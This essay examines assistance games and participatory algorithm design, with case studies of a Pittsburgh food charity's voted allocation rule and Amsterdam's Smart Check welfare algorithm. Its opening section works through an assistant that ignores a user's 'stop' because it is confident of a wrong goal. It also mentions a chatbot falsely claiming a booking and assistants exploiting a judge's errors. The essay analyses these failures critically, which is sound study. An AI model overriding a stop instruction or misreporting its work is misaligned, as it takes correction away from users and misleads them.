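Bayes' rule can only move probability between goals that the assistant already considers possible. Suppose the assistant considers only goals A and B, but the user wants C. If C is closer to A than to B, the user's answers will favour A, and the assistant may become 98 per cent sure that the user wants A. By the earlier calculation, it would then stop asking and act on the wrong goal.

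It might even continue after the user told it to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines how far such systems remain open to correction when their description of the possible rewards is wrong. An invented extension of the example shows the danger. In an assistance game, "stop" is one more piece of evidence. Suppose the assistant is 98 per cent sure of A and assumes that people always say "stop" when it is wrong, but also say it 10 per cent of the time when it is right. After hearing "stop", it is still 83 per cent sure of A:

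(0.98 × 0.1) ÷ (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.83

The assistant still estimates that acting is worth 4.9, while stopping is worth 0. It would prefer to ask the user why, but would carry on if nobody could answer. At 90 per cent certainty, the same instruction would have made it stop. Ignoring the instruction would be good for the user on average if the assistant's assumptions were correct, but if the real goal is C, the assistant does harm and the user's only remedy has failed.

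One reply is to let the list of goals grow. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that people form their goals during a conversation. Someone may begin by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and only later mention that it must contain no dairy. Their system uses a language model to propose new goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, it matched users' wishes better than systems without explicit goal tracking. Adding goals during the conversation makes C less likely to be missing, but the language model may also fail to propose it.

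A stop button that works regardless of what the assistant has inferred would be a more dependable safeguard. It would give the person a veto, whereas the basic model treats her instructions only as evidence of what she wants.

### Influence over what people say

An assistant that learns from people's answers can influence those answers by wording a question to favour one reply or by hiding a mistake. In principle, an assistance game gives it no reason to do so. The chatbot that falsely claimed to have booked a trip earned a good rating for the claim, but in an assistance game its reward would depend on whether the user had a booking. Deceiving her would only deprive the assistant of information it needs.

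This argument assumes that the reward in training reflects the person's goal. In Minecraft it did, because the program had the blueprint. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a description of each task, having one language model play a user who knows it, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. Deceiving the user would not help the assistant, because the judge would still find the task unfinished. But the judge's verdict would also be a proxy, and an assistant could exploit any mistakes the judge made. The method also works only for tasks that someone can describe in advance.

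The argument is weaker still if the person's goals can change. The original model holds θ fixed, so the assistant can discover the goal but cannot alter it. Ma and colleagues let goals develop during the conversation and define the reward as the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. Taken literally, that definition would reward an assistant for persuading someone who wanted a cake to make several easier purchases instead. They do not report such behaviour or train their system on this reward. But a theory in which goals can change also needs a way to tell when an assistant is helping people decide and when it is making the decision for them.

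### Help for several people

An assistant that learned its user's goal perfectly could still help the user write a cruel message to a former partner, because it would consider the recipient's interests only as much as the user does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension to groups with competing aims. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) develops it for a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards. Each person then has a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose the robot can garden or do repairs. Gardening is worth 6 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and repairs are worth 4 to Ann and 9 to Bob. Repairs have the higher total, 13 against 7. But if Ann convinces the robot that gardening is worth 10 to her and repairs nothing, it calculates totals of 11 for gardening and 9 for repairs, so it gardens. Ann gains 2 and Bob loses 8.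 Impossibility theorems from voting theory suggest that no rule can remove such incentives in general.

One partial solution is to have people reveal their preferences through work that benefits them, rather than through statements. Ann can then mislead the robot only by doing work that she values less. Suppose she loses 1 a day by doing this. Misleading the robot is worthwhile if one day is enough to convince it, but not if it takes three. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show for one such setting that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

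This result covers only people who work alongside the robot and are in a position to show it what they want, so it doesn't help the recipient of a cruel message, who takes no part in the game. Maximising the sum also raises Neth's problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's, and the robot can't learn from Ann or Bob whether it is fair to count them equally.

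## A food charity that let its stakeholders set the allocation rule

An assistant that serves several people needs a way to weigh their interests against each other, and in an assistance game the designers have to choose it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people affected help choose it. Over a year, the researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on a rule for distributing donated food.

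When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, it calls the charity. A staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Twenty per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations, although nobody planned this. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently. *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, by the charity's software platform, Food Rescue Hero, adds that a busy dispatcher may choose the first organisation that answers the phone, which favours organisations with someone free to take calls.

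The charity aimed to reduce food waste and feed people who lacked food, but dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient. A better rule had to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. The staff were unsure how to strike this balance, so they were open to letting others help decide.

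### Building a model of each participant

The 23 participants were the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. (A couple who volunteered together counted as one participant.)

The researchers first chose the factors that the rule could consider. They drew on an earlier study of the charity by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, and kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. Eight remained:

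- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood
- the median income there
- access to fresh food there
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it had received in three months
- the type of food

People in the earlier study also thought it mattered how fast an organisation could hand out food to its clients, but this is not one of the eight factors.

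Each participant then spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, thinking aloud while choosing who in each pair should get the donation. One recipient might be 10 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 20 per cent poverty, and the other 30 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 50 per cent.

From these choices the researchers fitted a model to each person, which gives every possible recipient a score:

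score = (weight of travel time × travel time) + (weight of poverty × poverty rate) + …

The model assumes that a person perceives each score with some random error and picks the recipient that seems better. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain that person's choices. Suppose one participant's model subtracts 1 point for every 10 minutes of driving and adds 1 for every 10 percentage points of poverty. The nearer recipient then scores 1 and the farther one 2. If another participant's model subtracts 2 points for every 10 minutes, the nearer recipient scores higher, with 0 against −1. Chatbot developers fit reward models to pairs of answers in much the same way, but they usually combine all the raters in one model, whereas here each participant had a separate one.

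In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, and tested the rules on a few pairs. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models.

In the third session, participants checked their two models. They answered 50 new comparisons, and a researcher showed them graphs of both models, without revealing which was which, and every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. They then picked the model that represented them better. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written.

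According to *WeBuildAI*, the fitted models predicted the new answers better overall. Across both kinds of model, agreement ranged from 56 to 94 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The other eight participants dropped out early because their schedules or jobs changed. Their fitted models were right about 82 per cent of the time on comparisons held back from training. The researchers used these models in the final rule, although the participants had never checked them.

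Whether a model represents someone depends on more than how accurately it predicts their answers. One participant from a recipient organisation chose his own rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A member of staff instead chose the fitted model because she found it more practical. Her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. The way researchers ask can therefore affect which goal they find.

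### Voting and the weight of each group

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting rule called the *Borda count* combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one in position k of a ranking gets m − k points, and the recipient with the most points across all the rankings comes first. The researchers chose this rule because it is simple and tolerates errors in the estimated rankings.

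Suppose there are three possible recipients and each group has one vote:

| Group | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients | C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **4** | **3** |

B wins, although only the staff put it first. If the volunteers' ranking counts four times, A wins with 8 points to B's 7 and C's 3, even though the other two groups put A last. If it counts three times, A and B tie. The winner can change without anyone changing their mind about the recipients, so the weights given to the groups are part of the goal.

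Lee and colleagues asked the participants to set these weights. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. They gave the most to staff because staff know the whole operation, and the least to donors because donors are not involved once the food has left. The donors agreed with this.

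The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. Of the 100 votes, each of the three staff members had about 15, each recipient organisation had 3, each volunteer about 3 and each donor about 2. One staff member therefore had about as many votes as five recipient organisations. The people who already ran the system kept nearly half the vote, which may be reasonable.

Voting also gives people a reason to misstate their views. With one vote per group, the recipients in the table could rank B last instead of second, and their favourite would then tie with the other two options at 3 points each. Lee and colleagues think such tactics are unlikely to work in their system, because a participant sets a model once and it then ranks recipients for many unpredictable donations. This argument is weaker for recipient organisations, because a pantry in a poor, remote neighbourhood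 knows that it will always benefit from more weight on poverty and less on travel time. But a single pantry has only 3 votes in 100. The researchers acknowledge that the question needs testing in practice.

### A test on past donations

The researchers ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018, and compared its selections with the dispatchers' choices. The rule selected only recipients that accepted the type of food and were open for at least two hours between the donation and 6 p.m.

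| Measure | Dispatchers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median neighbourhood poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median neighbourhood income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the lower half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |

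The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 if all organisations receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, close to the lowest the restrictions allowed. Compared with the dispatchers, the rule spread food much more evenly and sent it to somewhat poorer areas, over slightly shorter distances.

These are good results, but they come from a simulation in which every recipient accepts the food and a volunteer is always available. The dispatchers had to find organisations that would take each donation, which may explain part of the difference in distance. The measures in the table also overlap heavily with the factors the rule used to choose recipients, so they show that the rule worked as the participants had asked, but not how much of the food people ate.

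The comparison also does not isolate the effect of participation, because the researchers did not test a rule that they or the staff had written alone. All the participants' models gave priority to poorer neighbourhoods and treated distance as important, so a sensible designer with the same data might have achieved similar gains. Because the dispatchers' choices left room to improve on both need and distance, the simulation shows little about how the rule would work when one group can gain only if another loses.

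### What participants said about fairness

All the participants said they saw both the rule and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy because the charity had considered fairness and included several groups. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight participants felt more sympathy for the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves.

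Showing participants the other groups' models had mixed effects. One volunteer learned that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the rule fair but trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had.

The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member suggested that the charity had mostly heard from people who minded driving. Complaints alone would not have corrected this impression, because volunteers who were happy to drive further had nothing to complain about. Staff also discovered that they disagreed with one another, for example about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations.

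These opinions come from a small group who had volunteered, received $10 an hour and spent several sessions with the researchers. One donor said he considered the rule fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. It is unclear whether an organisation that had not taken part would also consider the rule fair after losing a donation.

The people who eat the food did not take part either. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them and that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. Clients know which food they can cook and which they throw away, though they might have had less to say about driving distances.

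### Use since 2019

The researchers connected the rule to the charity's record-keeping software. The resulting system listed the top 12 recipients for each donation, showed their points and indicated how each group had ranked them. A dispatcher made the final decision. Participants tried the system on a researcher's laptop, and in 2019 the researchers planned to test it next in daily operations.

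It is unclear whether that trial took place or how long the charity used the voting rule, if it did. Food Rescue Hero describes working with Lee and another researcher to identify the data that matter most in choosing recipients, so the research apparently influenced the charity's software. In *people over algorithms putting human expertise at the heart of smart tech*, the platform presents its technology as a support for staff judgement. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers an algorithm deployed at 412 Food Rescue, but that algorithm helps with the uncertain supply of volunteers and does not choose recipients.

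Lee and colleagues also built individual models for work scheduling, with 25 shift workers and three managers (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021, *Participatory Algorithmic Management*). The workers' preferences about their own shifts varied widely, but their models of how a manager should schedule fairly were more alike. This suggests that a group may agree on a fair rule more easily than its members' separate wishes would imply.

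*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes the closest recent parallel, a method for dividing public money among projects. Before the algorithm ran, a committee of citizens defined fields that became its parameters and affected which projects received funding. Participants afterwards got a "voting receipt" that explained how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget. Like the food charity's participants, the committee helped to set the rule itself, which Amsterdam's Participation Council could not do when the city consulted it about a welfare-screening algorithm.

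*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests extending the idea to AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. Each model could rank the options, and a Borda count could combine the rankings, as it did in Pittsburgh. But the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally and did not put shared control into practice.

### What theory can guarantee

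Without a long trial, theory can at least indicate what a group risks by letting its members influence the objective. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study a designer who shares out goods. Normally the designer asks how much each person would benefit from each item and maximises the total. In their version, people can also say how much they dislike inequality:

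value to a person = own benefit − α × (how far she is behind others) − β × (how far she is ahead of others)

Both distances are averages over all the other people. The designer asks each person for α and β and maximises the sum of these values.

Suppose two pantries can divide a load of food, and the whole load would bring a benefit of 10 to the first or 9 to the second. A designer who maximises total benefit gives it all to the first. If both pantries mildly dislike inequality (α = β = 0.1), this outcome has a value of 9 to the first and −1 to the second, or 8 in total. The participatory rule instead divides the load so that each gets a benefit of 4.74. Total benefit falls from 10 to 9.47, but total value by the pantries' own standard rises from 8 to 9.47. If the whole load would bring the second pantry a benefit of only 5, their dislike of inequality would be too weak to change the outcome,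 and the first would still get everything.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with two people and these values of α and β, the loss can never exceed a third of the original total benefit. For small values of α and β, this limit grows roughly in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, and it does not grow with the number of people. The gain can be many times larger than the loss.

This is reassuring for the group as a whole, but individual members can still lose a lot. In the example, the first pantry loses more than half its benefit. With n people, one of them can end up with about 1/n of what the usual rule would have given her. A group could therefore approve a change that causes little loss overall, with almost all of that loss falling on one member.

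The guarantee also depends on what people report. The gain can't be negative, because the designer measures it by the same reported values that the new rule maximises. If the reports are wrong or incomplete, the calculated gain may not be real. Shirali and colleagues assume that people can express their dislike of inequality, and they acknowledge that dishonest participants could exploit the method. Their results are mathematical, without a field test, and apply to this way of dividing goods rather than to the Borda count.

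*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that satisfying individual preferences about scarce resources may hinder progress towards justice. It proposes treating preferences as one signal within more expressive forms of democratic participation. The Pittsburgh method partly meets this objection because it asked participants which recipient should get the food, not what they wanted for themselves. But each comparison offered two recipients for one donation, so a participant who thought the charity should divide the load or find a refrigerated van could not express that by choosing. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, a survey by Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), also considers whether structured questions of this sort amount to participation, and sets out ten dimensions for judging how non-technical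 people take part.

### Support for the rule and resistance to proxy failure

The Pittsburgh project gives good evidence that people without programming experience can help build an allocation rule and consider the result fair. It also offers a practical way to combine several people's priorities, a problem that the mathematical model of an incomplete goal left open because it included only one principal. But the project did not test whether a rule built this way resists proxy failure, because nobody used the rule long enough to see how recipients and donors would respond.

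The rule favours organisations that have not had a donation recently, so one that wanted more food could register a second site with no history of donations. This would exploit the rule's check on past donations, and broad agreement on the rule would not prevent it. Participation might even make such tricks easier to find, since participants know how the rule works. Lee and colleagues recognise this danger.

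The target may also be incomplete. The rule sends more food to organisations that used to receive little, and some of them may be unable to hand it out before it spoils. Neighbourhood poverty rates and the Gini index would still look better, even if people ate the same amount of food or less. Stakeholders had told the researchers that the speed of distribution mattered, but the rule still left it out.

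Two features of the system would probably limit the damage. The rule only ranks a few hundred known organisations for each donation, so it exerts far less optimisation pressure than a feed or a coding agent in training. A dispatcher who knows that a pantry threw away its last delivery can also choose another. Participants valued having a person decide because staff know things that are not in the data, such as which organisation loves peaches and makes pies with them.

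Lee and colleagues planned to explore an open version that would let people join at any time and update their models. That would allow the kind of regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But a pantry that had to throw food away could change only the weights of the existing factors, so someone would have to start recording how much food went to waste before the rule could account for it.

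## Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm and its Participation Council

Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about an algorithm for screening benefit applications, whereas the food charity's stakeholders helped build its allocation rule. The council advised the city to abandon the algorithm. The city removed some of the variables the council had objected to and continued with the project for another 20 months, until a trial on real applicants went badly.

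The algorithm was called Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, covers the project from 2019, when the city began to design it.

### Fewer and fairer investigations

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant at home. Since then, a caseworker has looked through each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit without warning. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

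The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. It aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, which can follow when people receive benefits they are not entitled to.

Amsterdam officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

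Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or, in its final form, age. Lighthouse Reports' technical audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, explains that the model turned these features into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

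### A label taken from caseworkers' judgements

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy". The city wanted to catch real errors without troubling honest applicants, but the model learned to predict how city staff had judged earlier cases. This resembles using cost as a label for medical need, except that a hospital bill is an objective record, while the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on historical data will reproduce historical biases. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag members of that group too often.

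The past cases were also unrepresentative. Someone had already found them suspicious enough to investigate, so they included few ordinary applications. More than 50 per cent of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of all benefit recipients.

An invented calculation shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose that half of the training cases deserve investigation but only 7 per cent of real applications do, and that the deserving and undeserving cases otherwise look the same in both groups. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Among real applications, the odds shrink:

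(56 ÷ 44) × (7 ÷ 93) = 0.096

This is a probability of about 9 per cent. A real application would need a score of about 0.94 to have a 56 per cent chance of deserving investigation. A threshold that looks sensible in training can therefore flag far too many people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded from the later trial that Smart Check's threshold was too low.

### The council's advice to stop

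The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on work and welfare whether or not officials asked. In late 2021, Smart Check's developers presented the algorithm's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council and answered questions. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

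In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project, for three reasons listed on the City of Amsterdam's research page about it. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth and certain other variables as risk factors. It thought processing so much personal data was a disproportionate way to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

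The objection about proportionality rested on an estimate that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so Smart Check would have to profile 1,000 applicants to find about 30 cases of fraud. The council had reason to treat this profiling as a further intrusion, even though caseworkers already read every application, because a caseworker reading a form does not compare the applicant with a statistical profile of people who have been in trouble before.

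The developers responded by removing age and other potentially discriminatory variables, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. These changes partly addressed the Participation Council's complaint about discrimination, but could not resolve its objections that the project was disproportionate and lacked democratic control. The council had rejected the goal of scoring applicants for suspicion, and the city responded by changing how it calculated the score. Elected city councillors heard about the trial only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said it was clear that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

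Removing variables is also a weak protection against discrimination, as the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explained two months after the council's advice. In its example, a school stops using applicants' nationality to select them but still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because its model uses postcodes, which are closely related to nationality. Smart Check's developers avoided postcodes, but other features could carry similar information.

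Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but none of them represented the people it would screen.

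### Four measures of the same model

The city tested the first version of the model in May 2022 and found that it was biased against men and migrants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

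Judging whether a model is biased requires choosing a measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, and they do not all support the same conclusion. The last column shows a hypothetical change to the model.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
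| False-positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people needing no investigation that it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 30.4% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

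The city chose to equalise the false-positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. This choice is defensible, but it can widen the gap in the false discovery rate. Suppose the city stops flagging the 80 lowest-scoring of every 530 flagged non-Dutch applicants, and half of those 80 flags were wrong. This equalises the false-positive shares and narrows the gaps in the flag rate and the false-positive rate. But the gap in the false discovery rate grows from 6 percentage points to 9, because the city has dropped the doubtful flags on non-Dutch applicants and kept equally doubtful flags on Dutch applicants.

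The measures conflict because the two groups in the data differ. The published figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants counted as investigation-worthy. For any group, the definitions lead to this equation:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × D/(1 − D) × T

Here p is the share of the group that is investigation-worthy, D is the false discovery rate, and T is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. The term p/(1 − p) is 0.89 for the Dutch group and 1.48 for the non-Dutch group. If D and T were the same for both groups, then unless the model made no false flags, it would still flag non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation at 1.67 times the rate of Dutch applicants who needed none.

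The equation shows that an imperfect model cannot close every gap at once when the groups differ, but a sufficiently bad model could improve on all four measures together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed that reducing the gap in false-positive rates will widen the gap on another measure.

Each measure is therefore a proxy for fairness that leaves out something the others include. All except the flag rate also depend on people's judgement of who deserved investigation. If a biased caseworker considers an honest migrant suspicious, the model's flag counts as correct and is left out of the false-positive figures. The city's staff chose the measure, but the choice depends on whether a needless investigation is worse than an unequal chance of one. People who have been investigated are well placed to discuss that. Their Participation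 Council stopped taking part after giving its advice in March 2022.

### Reweighting and the trial

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias. They used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation.

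For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases carry the label "investigation-worthy" and 40 do not. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, each group has a total weight of 50. Once the Western cases are balanced in the same way, nationality is no longer correlated with the label in the weighted data. The model is then less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as suspicious.

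This worked on past data. Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same false-positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after reweighting. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes.

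The 2023 trial covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences for the applicant. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Equal false-positive shares on past data had been a condition for going ahead, but they turned out to be a superficial sign of success.

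Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The low threshold explains why there were too many flags, but not why they fell on different groups. Chance may have contributed. For example, if the trial included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the women and 8.2 per cent of the men, the ratio would be 1.22. A difference at least that large would arise about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The same ratio would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment if there were more wrongful flags in each group.

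### Two accounts of the result

The city and the journalists describe the trial differently. The city reports on its research page that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that there were more investigations than before, with almost no change in the likelihood that an investigation was justified. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it concludes that the system was no more effective than the caseworkers.

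These accounts are hard to reconcile. If half of all investigations are needless and the model sends 130 people for investigation where caseworkers would send 100, the number investigated needlessly rises from 50 to 65. Unless the two accounts use different comparisons, false positives can fall while investigations rise only if the share of investigations that are warranted increases considerably.

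The sources also differ on when the trial took place and how it worked. It ran from April to August 2023 according to the city's research page, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection process, which left the city without a current comparison. The two may have run side by side until the model took over in June, but this is a guess. If the model did replace the caseworkers' selection, any claim that it outperformed them depends on a comparison with earlier applications.

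Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, because it published its data and code, while the city's page gives no performance figures. Its audit also has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals, and the tests did not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results. The two sides disagree less about bias than they seem to, because a difference between groups can exist in the trial data and still be too uncertain to show that the model would keep discriminating.

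The city stopped the project because of that uncertainty. De Koning conceded that nobody could "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, though he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended it later that month, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

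### Consultation and the power to decide

Critics of participation in AI had predicted much of this. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look legitimate but gives them no influence over it. They distinguish short-term consultation from longer partnerships that aim at justice. They also note that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can become a performance whose recommendations the experts ignore.

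Consultation is also the usual form of participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects asked people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. Many of the researchers had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Among other questions, the paper recommends asking what is "on the table" in any project. In Amsterdam, the list of variables was open to discussion but the decision to build the system was not, although the council gave its opinion on that anyway.

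Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that this keeps happening because public bodies have to document participation, so they favour contributions that fit their records, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A demand not to deploy a system fits none of the categories and goes unrecorded. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and trace it through 22 documents about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit and a surveillance law in Oakland.

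Pandey and Saxena's theory fits Amsterdam only in part. Developers could carry out the request to remove year of birth and report it as a result of participation, but they could not do this with the demand to stop. Yet that demand stayed on the record because the city published it. The developers knew what the council wanted, but the council had no authority to make them comply. Pandey and Saxena consider legal requirements insufficient on their own, since an agency can satisfy them with documents. Even in Oakland, where participation partly escaped the trap, organisers saw at once that an exception for "exigent circumstances" could let officials evade the law. The three cases illustrate different forms of the trap but cannot show how common it is.

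The city's research page gives a more favourable interpretation. It calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase and points out that the city council's concerns eventually reflected those of the Participation Council. This interpretation has some merit, because the consultation did change the model and the Participation Council's warning about discrimination proved sound.

The city's decision to stop matched the council's advice, but that does not show that the council influenced it. The city stopped because it could not rule out discrimination, and it did not accept that scoring applicants was disproportionate or undemocratic. If the trial had shown equal false-positive shares, the project would probably have continued against the council's advice. Before stopping, the city ran nearly 1,600 applicants through a system that their representatives had asked it not to test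 on anyone.

Giving the Participation Council a veto would have raised difficulties, because its members were not elected and the city also has duties to taxpayers and to people whom an early check could keep out of debt. A milder rule would have been enough to bring the dispute into the open, such as requiring elected councillors to vote before the city tests a system on real people against the Participation Council's advice. The councillors would then have had to decide in 2022 whether this kind of profiling was acceptable.

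Stopping Smart Check also left in place the old selection process and the bias the city had measured in its own caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the city had decided to go back to a process with the same kind of problem. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always maintained that. The power to halt the algorithm would not have helped with this, because the people affected would also have needed a say over what the city did instead.

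Van der Vliet and fellow advocates wanted the city to deal instead with living costs that rose faster than benefits, recipients' duty to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such an algorithm would have used similar methods for a different goal, which no choice of variables or fairness measure could have given Smart Check.

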